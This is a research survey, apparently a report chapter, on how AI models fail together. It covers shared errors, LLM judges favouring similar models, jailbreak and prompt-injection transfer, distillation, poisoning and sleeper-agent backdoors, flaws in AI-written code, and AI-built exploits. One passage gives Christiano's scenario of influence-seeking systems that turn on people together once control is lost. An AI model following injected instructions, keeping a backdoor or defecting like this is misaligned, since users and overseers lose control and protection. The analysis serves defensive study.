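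A trick that fools a shared hiring algorithm is similar to a software exploit. An attacker who needs only one victim, like an applicant who needs only one job, can pick the easiest target. An ensemble of models is harder to fool than a single model if the trick works on only a few of its members. But if every company uses the same ensemble, it is also a monoculture, and an input that fools it will work everywhere.

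### How often different models give the same wrong answer

An ensemble or a second supplier helps most when the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do, using three datasets. The first came from a public leaderboard and had 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The second came from another leaderboard and had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs.

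One study compared pairs of AI models on two leaderboards. When both models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

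Random picking is a low baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If 70% of the models that miss a question choose one wrong answer, 20% choose another and 10% choose a third, two of them will agree 54% of the time even if they have nothing else in common. This does not as easily explain why a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

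The researchers also simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When 20 employers each picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Random rankings would have left out only 0.3%, while perfect rankings would have left out 75% because every employer would have interviewed the same people. A higher exclusion rate in this simulation therefore shows that the rankings agree more, whether or not they are accurate.

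Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that takes accuracy into account:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. If both are right on 90% of four-option questions, they would both be right on 81% and choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3%. A κ of zero means no more agreement than independence predicts. If two models with these accuracies actually agree on 90% of questions, κ is about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two nearly undecided models count as similar even if their top choices differ.

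Goel and colleagues found with this measure that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also tested models as judges of other models' answers, a common way to check AI systems when human experts are too slow or expensive. Nine judges graded 39 models, and each tended to give higher marks to models similar to itself. The average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84. After the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. A judge from another company therefore avoids obvious favouritism but may still approve mistakes it would make itself.

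*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in its sample got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000, and sometimes all chose the same wrong answer. The models may share a misconception, but a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about real events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro describes the three as in effect a single oracle with noise. This correlation is weak evidence that the models share a flaw, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The outcome is the same for every forecaster, which makes their errors correlate even when their forecasts are independent. For example, two forecasters whose forecasts vary independently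 around 50% by about 20 percentage points would have an error correlation of about 0.86 on events that happen half the time.

### Hard questions or shared flaws

A similar problem affects the leaderboard studies. As in the Eckhardt-Lee model, if some questions are harder than others, two models will fail together more often than expected from their overall accuracies, even if their mistakes on each question are independent. With a baseline calculated only from accuracy, this excess counts as similarity between the models.

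Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a baseline that includes question difficulty. (Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper and the one by Kim and colleagues.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which estimates the chance of a correct response from the ability of the test-taker and the properties of the question:

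P(correct) = Φ(a × θ + d)

θ is the model's ability. The number d is higher for easier questions, and a describes how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. With difficulty included, the correlations became much smaller, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This method can miss correlation because it estimates a question's difficulty from the models' answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, almost all the correlation between them disappeared, because the method treated questions they all failed as hard. The correlation appeared when the researchers added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right. If nearly all available models had the same blind spot, the method could count their shared errors as difficulty.

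Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of joint failure look independent. An extreme baseline could give each question its own hidden setting that determines which models fail on it. This would leave no correlation to measure, but it would not explain why those models fail together. A claim that models are too similar therefore makes sense only for a stated baseline and group of models.

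The largest comparison, Zinner's working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Future Shock, August 2026), supports the same conclusion. It covers 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA score between pairs of models was 0.498. After an adjustment for question difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. These measures aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that difficulty accounts for most of the overlap in a typical pair. Only about 4% of possible pairs had enough questions in common to be included.

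Zinner then gave 1,500 new questions to ten models. After the adjustment, a small positive dependence of 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093) remained between models from different families. When he grouped the models by the questions they failed, the groups hardly matched the companies that made the models, so the number of suppliers is a poor measure of the number of independent opinions.

These results conflict less than the headline numbers suggest. Researchers agree that models often fail on the same questions, but disagree about whether this happens more often than it would with independent models, because they differ on how much overlap to expect from independent models. The unadjusted figure is the relevant one when one model is used to check another, since a mistake that both make goes undetected whatever its cause. Finding out whether training on similar data has given the models a common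 flaw requires an adjusted figure, and on current evidence the average excess is small.

The average can still hide pairs of models that are almost the same, such as the Google and Writer models. It also doesn't show whether a "hard" question is hard for everyone or only for language models. Giving people the same questions would help distinguish the two, since a question that most people answer easily and most models get wrong is better evidence of a shared flaw. None of these studies measures deliberate attacks, in which someone searches for inputs that make models fail.

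### Identical copies of one model

Copies of a single model have the same weights, so a mistake that comes from the weights is present in all of them. Their answers can still differ because they may have different instructions and because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. Asking three copies to look for a bug in a program therefore helps more than asking one if each might miss it by chance, but not if the model always misses that kind of bug.

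Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, lists correlation among the ways Claude differs from a human professional. Every copy of a model generation has the same weights, so the copies' choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. A model with a mistaken idea about one kind of contract may repeat it to everyone who asks, whereas a lawyer with the same idea would harm only some clients. The constitution also tells Claude not to go along with other AI agents, including copies of itself, if they drift towards something harmful. This could work when instructions have misled some copies but not others, but it is less likely to work when the error is in the weights, because every copy has it.

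In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a much more extreme danger, in which a society that depends on automated systems can no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure". A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few systems to behave badly, which disrupts the conditions that other systems rely on and causes more of them to fail. In his account, some of the systems learned to seek influence during training, and they behave well only because it benefits them. Once people could no longer recover control, many of these systems would lose their reason to cooperate at about the same time, without needing to communicate. They would not have to be identical, but copies of one model would be especially likely to respond in the same way.

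Studies of exam questions cannot test this scenario because they measure how models fail under ordinary conditions. Zinner came slightly closer in an experiment that gave a group of models the same severe conflict between instructions. Joint failures became 4.3 times as common (interval 3.4 to 5.9). The experiment shows that a shared input can make different models fail together, but Zinner cautions that it does not measure how often such conflicts occur in real use.

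## Attacks and hidden flaws that carry over between AI models

Two models that get different exam questions wrong can still be vulnerable to the same attack, because attackers search among inputs that ordinary users rarely type. An attack transfers when it is developed against one model and also works on another. Transfer matters most when an attacker cannot experiment freely on the target. Anyone can download an open model, whose weights are public, try millions of inputs on it in private, and send only the successful ones to a commercial product.

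Most measurements of transfer between language models concern two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of its user.

### Why an attack on one model can work on another

In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it, and that the same altered picture often fooled other classifiers. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used an automated search on open chatbot models to find text that made the models answer harmful requests. Some of that text also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen, though much better on some than on others.

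Attacks likely carry over between AI models partly because the models have similar training data. Two models that learn from much of the same text can pick up the same misleading patterns, and an input that imitates such a pattern may mislead both. The models may also have similar representations, the numbers a model computes internally for each input. Many products are made by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further. Models fine-tuned from the same original are more likely to have both similarities because they keep much of what the original learned.

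Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the representation-based explanation in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They gave 20 open models the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts and compared all 380 ordered pairs of models. To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each prompt, listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. The similarity score is the number of entries in both models' lists divided by the number in either. If the two lists share 60 of their 100 entries, the score is 60/140, or 0.43.

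The more similar two models' representations were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair had weak transfer on this measure, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similar representations cannot be the only cause of transfer.

Similar models might also have had similar safety training, which could explain the correlation. To test this, Angell and colleagues made models more alike by distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The students learned from their teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and saw none of their answers to harmful ones. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared entries in 100 to about 59. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks developed on the student worked better on the teacher after distillation.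 This is good evidence that similarity itself increases transfer. It also means a company cannot prevent this kind of imitation just by training its model to refuse harmful requests.

*One Leak Away* (2025) examines shared ancestry more directly, using models fine-tuned from the same version of Llama 2. A simple predictor used the original model's representations of a jailbreak to tell, with about 75% accuracy, whether the jailbreak would transfer to a fine-tuned model the predictor had not seen. Someone who has the original model can therefore predict, imperfectly, which jailbreaks will work on models fine-tuned from it.

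Attacks can transfer poorly even between models that share a brand name. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports tests on four generations of Google's open Gemma models. Attacks produced harmful answers 12.3 to 33.7% of the time on the generation they were developed against, but only 1.4 to 7.9% of the time on the others. An earlier version of the paper counted every non-refusal as a successful transfer, which gave rates of 14 to 52%. A model may respond to a jailbreak with something useless or harmless, so transfer rates are hard to interpret unless researchers check what the answers contain.

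### Transfer between current models

The newest measurements of how well attacks carry over vary widely by target. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes automated attackers trained on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to produce prompt injections. With the targets set to medium reasoning, one attacker succeeded on 91% of 100 new goals against Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 75% against the larger GPT-OSS-120B. It succeeded at most 3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and several versions of GPT-5.

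These attacks worked better on one Google model than on OpenAI's own GPT-5, and failed on that Google model's successor. The effect of the reasoning setting also varied by model. Up to 45% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when it was set to reason less, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite became more vulnerable when set to reason more. A buyer who looks only at the name of the supplier, or even of the model, could easily misjudge the risk.

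In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted Zou and colleagues' 2023 search method to optimise attacks on small open models. These attacks did not transfer to GPT-5, but another method, which could query GPT-5 and learn from its responses, succeeded about 5% of the time. Low transfer therefore does not make a model safe, but it forces attackers to work on the model itself, where its owner may notice them.

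Attacks written by people may transfer better between models than those found by automated search. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of late 2025. To count, an attack had to make the model carry out a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, give the user no sign of it. The researchers then tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on all the models.

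Attacks transferred best from resistant models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the others 44 to 81% of the time. The attacks that broke Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus but worked on other weak models 25 to 64% of the time.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. This may be right, but the pattern could also appear without a common flaw, because an attack that works on the hardest target will often work on easier ones too. They also acknowledge that contestants could adapt a successful attack for other models, which may inflate the transfer rates. Still, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, which is hard to explain by unrelated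 flaws.

A later contest produced much less transfer. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected attacks that people had written to make an AI payment agent break its rules, and replayed them in a simulated bank on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Of the 2,809 attacks from levels where the agent could pay only approved recipients, 73 got at least one model to pay someone else when Uchibeke replayed the attacker's whole conversation. These 73 attacks worked on an average of 1.8 models each: 33 worked on one model, 28 on two, and 12 on three to five.

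Counting exact messages understates how widely an attack technique can work. One technique worked on seven different models, while no single message worked on more than five. That technique appeared in 103 of the attempts and accounted for 111 of the 130 successes in these replays. An attacker who knows it can reword the message for each target, so a new model may block a particular message but remain vulnerable to the technique. The test covers only payments. Uchibeke's company proposed the separate payment check that the study evaluates, but that commercial interest has little bearing on the comparison between models.

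### Counting the attacks needed to break a pool

A table of transfer rates does not show how much work it would take to break most of the models in it. If each attack works on a quarter of the models, for instance, the attacks might all break the same quarter or each break a different one. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure that separates these cases. For a pool of M models, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is:

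SAR = k/M

Here k is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share, 1 − δ, of the pool, where δ is the share the attacker is willing to leave unbroken. A low SAR means that a few attacks are enough. If no set of attacks can break the chosen share, SAR is 1 by definition.

Consider three pools of four models, A to D, and four possible attacks:

| | Attack 1 breaks | Attack 2 breaks | Attack 3 breaks | Attack 4 breaks | Attacks needed to break all four | SAR |
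|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One flaw in common** | A, B, C, D | none | none | none | 1 | 0.25 |
| **Two pairs with a common flaw** | A, B | C, D | none | none | 2 | 0.50 |
| **No flaws in common** | A | B | C | D | 4 | 1.00 |

In all three pools, exactly one attack works on each model, and an average attack breaks 25% of the models. But breaking every model takes four times as many attacks in the last pool as in the first. The number of attacks needed also depends on how many models the attacker wants to break. To break half of them, one attack is enough in either of the first two pools, and two are enough in the last.

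Finding the smallest set of attacks is very hard for real models, because there are so many possible inputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead look for one input that breaks as many models as possible, remove those models, and repeat the search on the rest until they have broken the chosen share of models.

This procedure can overestimate the number of attacks needed, even if each step finds the best available input. Suppose a pool has six models, numbered 1 to 6. One attack breaks models 1, 2 and 3, another breaks 4, 5 and 6, and a third breaks 2, 3, 4 and 5. The search chooses the third attack first because it breaks the most models, and then needs the other two to break models 1 and 6. It uses three attacks, although the first two would have broken all six models.

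Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proved a limit on this error:

estimated k ≤ true k × (1 + ln τ/α)

τ is the number of models the attacker has to break. α is the quality of the search, so α = 1 means that every step finds the input that breaks the most remaining models. For eight models and a perfect search, the estimate can be at most about 3.1 times the true number. If each step finds an input only half as good as the best one, the limit is about 5.2 times. Nobody can observe α for real models, so the formula explains where the error comes from but does not give a margin of error for a particular result.

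The researchers first tried the measure on simple programs that recognise handwritten digits. They built pools of 20 programs with different amounts of variety in design and training, and the most varied pool had the highest SAR. They then trained 20 varied programs on labels from a single teacher. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of them fell substantially, but the success rate of attacks on individual programs hardly changed, so testing the programs one at a time would have missed that the monoculture had become worse.

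### What distillation did to two pools of language models

Many developers now improve a model by training it on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek, for example, trained versions of Qwen and Llama on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. If several companies train their models on the outputs of the same few models, their products may also share more weaknesses.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared two pools of language models before distillation, after distillation on R1, and after further distillation on Claude Opus. One pool had six models, five of them versions of Qwen. The other had eight models from five developers. The table gives the mean number of attacks that the search needed to break every model in the pool, over 100 harmful requests:

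| | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pool of six** | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| **Pool of eight** | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |

In the pool of eight, training on R1 lowered the mean by 25%, and further training on Claude Opus lowered it by another 6%. In the pool of six, the drops were 6% and then 44%. These results do not show which teacher is riskier, because the models always learned from R1 first. The paper calls the second teacher Opus 4.6 in the abstract and the main results but Opus 4.5 in the introduction and parts of the appendix.

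Several models already shared many of the weaknesses before any of this training. Breaking half of the original six models took only 1.2 attacks on average. Distillation lowered this average to 1.0, close to the minimum.

The pools became easier to break, but the comparison does not prove that sharing a teacher was the reason. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals whatever the source of the data, which is why Angell and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into their own training. If every model becomes easier to break, one attack will tend to break more of them at once. The original models in the pool of six also had no safety training, so distillation may have lowered the count partly by making them better at answering all requests, including harmful ones. A stronger test would train a second copy of each pool on several unrelated teachers and compare the two.

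An experiment with ten smaller models provides some evidence that the effect was more than general weakening. After distillation on R1, the SAR for breaking 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while the average robustness of individual models fell by 5.3%. Because these are different measures, the gap is only suggestive.

The search adds more uncertainty. Unless it breaks every model for a request, that request gets the highest possible score, as if every model had needed its own attack. A search that works better on distilled models would therefore lower the mean even if the original models shared just as many flaws. Other search methods gave the same general trend, so this effect is less likely to explain the whole fall.

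The attackers in these experiments also had unusually good access. The models were small and open, with at most 32 billion parameters in the pool of six, and the main search method used their internal probabilities to choose each piece of text. Customers of a commercial product normally cannot see these probabilities, and the company can watch for repeated attempts. The counts of 1.7 or 3.8 attacks therefore cannot be used to estimate how many it would take to break the leading commercial models.

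### Flaws planted or passed on during training

An attacker who can influence a model's training can create a vulnerability and exploit it later, unlike in the 1970 American maize epidemic, where the crop was already vulnerable when the fungus arrived. Attackers can influence training because developers collect much of their data from public websites and code repositories, where strangers can add material.

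*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reviews several experiments on poisoned data. Schuster and colleagues found that a handful of specially written files could steer a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions, and that an attacker could limit the effect to one project. Aghakhani and colleagues showed that the harmful material can be placed in parts of a file that the model never repeats word for word, so filters for known bad code miss it. Carlini and colleagues concluded that poisoning the enormous web datasets used to train many models was practical at modest cost.

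Poisoned data could weaken models that were not built from the same base model, because competing companies collect much of the same public text. The experiments make this plausible, but they do not show one planted flaw spreading through several companies' commercial models. Developers clean and weight their data differently, and a poison that works on one model may have little effect on another.

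A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write exploitable code whenever its prompt met a certain condition and to behave normally otherwise. They then gave it standard safety training, but the backdoor remained. The experiment does not show how often a backdoor would arise by accident or how easily an outsider could plant one.

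If a widely used foundation model had such a backdoor, the companies that fine-tune it might all pass it on without knowing. Their test results would probably look normal, because testers would have no reason to include the trigger.

Distillation can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed anything that seemed related to the preference and trained a student model on the remaining numbers. The student acquired the preference anyway. A tendency towards harmful answers could spread in the same way. Filtering the data does little to prevent this, because no single example shows the trait.

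Cloud and colleagues found that this transmission generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. It therefore matters most when a company trains new models on the outputs of closely related models. It probably does not explain the results for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus, whose students mostly came from other model families. Those students may instead have developed representations more like their teachers', as in the experiment by Angell and colleagues, or learned to respond to requests in similar ways.

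### The same flaws in many AI-written programs

A model can also spread flaws through the software it writes. If thousands of developers ask the same model for a login page, they may get thousands of pages with the same mistake, even though each program has different code and a different owner. Companies whose products contain no AI could still share a weakness because the same model wrote part of their code.

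In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Yamin and colleagues (2026) looked for such repetition in 1,050 programs. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, to build five types of application, such as online shops and blogs. They then used two automatic scanners to look for security flaws. They treated two flaws as the same if both involved the same visible feature, such as a login form, and broke the same security rule.

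Depending on the model, 12 to 36% of the distinct flaws appeared in more than one version of the program when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Between 42 and 59% of the flaws in one type of application also appeared in the other types.

Kordonsky and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could predict flaws without seeing the code. For each model, they made a table of the flaws that tended to accompany each visible feature, then used it to predict flaws in programs from a type of application they had left out of the table. At least one prediction was right for 43 to 94% of programs, depending on the model, the type of application and the scanner.

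This definition of success is generous, because the attacker gets several guesses and needs only one to match a scanner's warning. Scanners also raise false alarms, and the researchers did not have to break into the programs. Some flaws are so common that a general list might do nearly as well as a table made for one model. Trying each model's table on the other models' programs would help show how much of the pattern is specific to one model.

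The paper also found that flaws recurred more often across types of application than within one type, and concludes that they depend more on the model than on the type of application. But the comparison across types gave each flaw more programs to match. For a flaw in an online shop, the other four types included about four times as many programs as the shops alone, so the researchers should expect more matches there even if the type of application mattered a good deal.

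Choosing a different model may not remove the common flaws. Ghanem cites an analysis by Tihanyi and colleagues of about 331,000 C programs generated by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same kinds of error. Models have changed since then, so 62% is a poor estimate for new code, but models from different suppliers would be expected to make similar errors if they had learned from much of the same public code.

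### One model as builder, defender and tester

Repeated flaws are less dangerous if somebody catches them before release. Software companies have traditionally split the work among a builder who writes the program, a defender who reviews and protects it, and a tester who tries to break it. Ghanem argues that the protection this separation provides may largely disappear when one model, or several closely related ones, does all three jobs. The model may tend to overlook in review, and fail to test for, the same flaws it tends to write.

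Ghanem expresses this with an extension of the Eckhardt-Lee model of programs that fail together. For a task x, let b(x) be the chance that the builder introduces a certain kind of flaw, and t(x) the chance that the reviewer misses it. If chance alone decides the rest, the probability that a flaw gets past both is:

P(escape) = E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the builder and the reviewer tend to struggle with the same tasks.

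Suppose 10% of tasks are difficult for a model. On those, it writes a flaw half the time and misses 80% of flaws when reviewing. On the other tasks, it writes a flaw 2% of the time and misses 10%. Overall, it writes a flaw in 6.8% of tasks, and its average miss rate across tasks is 17%. If the two kinds of mistake were independent, a flaw would go undetected in about 1.2% of tasks. The actual figure is 4.2%, because most of the flaws are in the tasks where the model is a poor reviewer.

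A reviewer that is no better on average can catch many more flaws if it struggles with different tasks. If the reviewer has the same 17% miss rate but its difficult tasks are a different 10%, flaws escape in only 0.8% of tasks. Adding the original model a third time, as a tester, helps much less than its average miss rate suggests. With the same miss rates as before, it lowers the escapes from 4.2% to 3.2%, while an independent tester with a 17% miss rate would lower them to 0.7%.

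A company can measure how much the failures of its builder and reviewer models overlap without knowing why the models make mistakes. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which the reviewer misses the builder's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from other sources. In the example, the reviewer misses about 61% of the builder's flaws but only 17% of the others, a ratio of 3.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two models fail independently.

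Ghanem hypothesizes that a builder, a defender and a tester that use the same model can all miss the same security flaws, but nobody has yet measured this across all three roles. The closest evidence is that models often favour answers like their own when they act as judges, and that separately generated programs often fail on the same inputs. Both findings make a shared blind spot likely, but neither shows how many security flaws would get past all three.

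Automated systems can find many flaws. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, they found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 previously unknown ones in real open-source software. Ghanem accepts this as evidence of real ability. But the organisers planted the 63 flaws, so the result does not show how well a model would find the flaws it tends to write itself.

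Conventional tools can cover some of the gaps because they do not learn from the same data as the model. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes, which does not require judging which code looks safe. But it may miss a bug that shows one customer another customer's records, because the program does not crash. A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error, but only relative to a specification (the written description of what the program should do), which may itself be wrong.

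Human reviewers may not be independent of the model either, because someone who reads its verdict before examining a program may adopt its assumptions and mistakes. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Ghanem therefore recommends that reviewers reach their own judgement before seeing the model's.

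## Whether variety among AI systems slows an attacker

An attacker whose method works on one AI model but fails on another can adapt it and try again. A mixture of models slows this attacker only if each adaptation takes a lot of effort, and AI is making parts of that work much easier. Researchers have begun to test mixed groups of models, but rarely against an attacker who keeps adapting.

### When one more variant is worth attacking

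Suppose k variants are equally common, and an attacker who broke all of them would gain V. Each variant is then worth V/k. If it costs c to adapt an attack to one more variant, doing so pays as long as:

V/k > c

Variety therefore deters this attacker only when k is greater than V/c. If V is $1 million and c is $100,000, deterring the attacker takes more than 10 variants. If c falls to $10,000, it takes more than 100. These figures are illustrative, but few buyers could find even 10 AI models with different weaknesses.

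Some models have far more users than others, and the rarer ones are safer only while adapting an attack to them is expensive. Suppose one model has half the users, ten others have 5% each, and an attacker who pays $100,000 to adapt an attack to each model profits only from the most common one. If each adaptation cost $10,000 instead, all eleven models would be worth attacking.

Models that fall to the same attack count as one variant here because, as with systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), only the number of distinct attacks matters.

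The formula leaves out the cost of the first attack, the risk of getting caught, and any patching while the attacker works. If defenders fix the weakness everywhere a week after the first attack, an attacker who needs three weeks to adapt the attack to each new variant reaches only the first variant, but one who needs 12 hours can reach 14 more. The formula also assumes that the attacker wants a profit, so it is little help in predicting attacks by a government or a saboteur.

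### What it costs to turn a known flaw into an exploit

Most evidence on how much work an attack takes comes from ordinary software. It covers building an exploit for a known flaw rather than adapting an exploit from one variant to another, but both tasks turn knowledge of a weakness into a working attack.

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on flaws that already had patches. Experts used to need weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. The WannaCry worm of 2017, for example, appeared 59 days after Microsoft's patch.

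The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced eight exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. The total cost was $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. It also produced eight exploits from 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. Windows' automatic patching service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of enrolled machines.

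At $2,000 per adaptation, it would take more than 500 variants to deter an attacker who stands to gain $1 million. But a real attack costs more than the exploit alone. The Firefox tests ran against only the JavaScript engine, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also point out that attackers have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

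Exploits for simpler targets cost far less. *PoCGen* (2025) describes a system that builds demonstration exploits for packages in npm, a public collection of JavaScript code. It succeeded on 76 of 126 recent flaws, at an average of 2.5 cents and 11 minutes per attempt. The system in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) averaged 97 cents and about eight minutes for each suspected flaw in JavaScript or Java code. However, *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) notes that exploit generation with leading models often takes a lot of computing, and that the models frequently refuse. Refusals make exploit generation harder for an outsider, though not for someone running an open model without safeguards.

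Attackers may also need less information now. Ghanem cites an experiment in which an AI agent exploited most of a set of real flaws when given a written description of each, but only a small fraction without one. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a more recent account by someone whose agents, given a rough idea of what a flaw concerned, found it before the patch was public. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that keeping the details secret until a patch is ready may no longer delay attackers much.

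### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attacks have changed less dramatically. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to the group's figures, given in Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Exploitation of flaws unknown to the software's maker rose from 8 a month to 11, so more than half of the overall increase seems to have come from flaws that were already public. The group raises the possibility that attackers are using AI to study patches.

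*Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google also found an AI framework designed to analyse patches and generate exploits from them. This makes the explanation more plausible, although one tool cannot account for a trend that began months earlier.

The security company VulnCheck found a smaller change, with the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). But the number exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Although a model can write an exploit in an hour, attackers have not yet exploited most flaws. Only 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026 had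 known attacks by August.

Attackers who use AI against a widely shared product can move very quickly. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes a campaign in which AI agents attacked PaperCut NG/MF, a print management program. The agents compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and the campaign hit 440 installations in 48 countries. In total, it breached 395 organisations (Markovic 2026, *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*). All of them ran the same product, so the campaign is good evidence of how far one flaw can reach, but it does not show how much slower the attackers would have been if some of the victims had used a different product.

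### What defenders gain from the same tools

AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck thinks the evidence so far favours the defenders. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had reported more than 23,000 findings. Of these, 126 had become published vulnerabilities, and one of those had a confirmed attack. That low count is only limited reassurance, because it excludes any attacks on the thousands of flaws that remain unpublished.

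A defender's discovery can also help attackers. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within a week. Owners also have more flaws to patch. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had counted over 67,000 newly published flaws in 2026 by September, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

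Some developers have responded by releasing patches sooner. Mozilla, for example, moved Firefox's small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Faster patching helps a mixture of products less because each product needs its own patches, though AI also reduces the work of making them.

In the cost model, if each variant costs defenders d and deterrence takes about V/c variants, the defenders spend about V × d/c in total. Suppose V is $1 million, c is $100,000 and d is $20,000. Ten variants then cost $200,000. If AI cuts both c and d to a tenth, the defenders need 100 variants at $2,000 each, and the total is still $200,000. Cheaper attacks alone therefore don't make variety ineffective, but they do if the attacker's costs fall faster than the defenders', or if the cheap new variants share flaws, as many programs written by language models do.

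### Adapting an attack to another AI model

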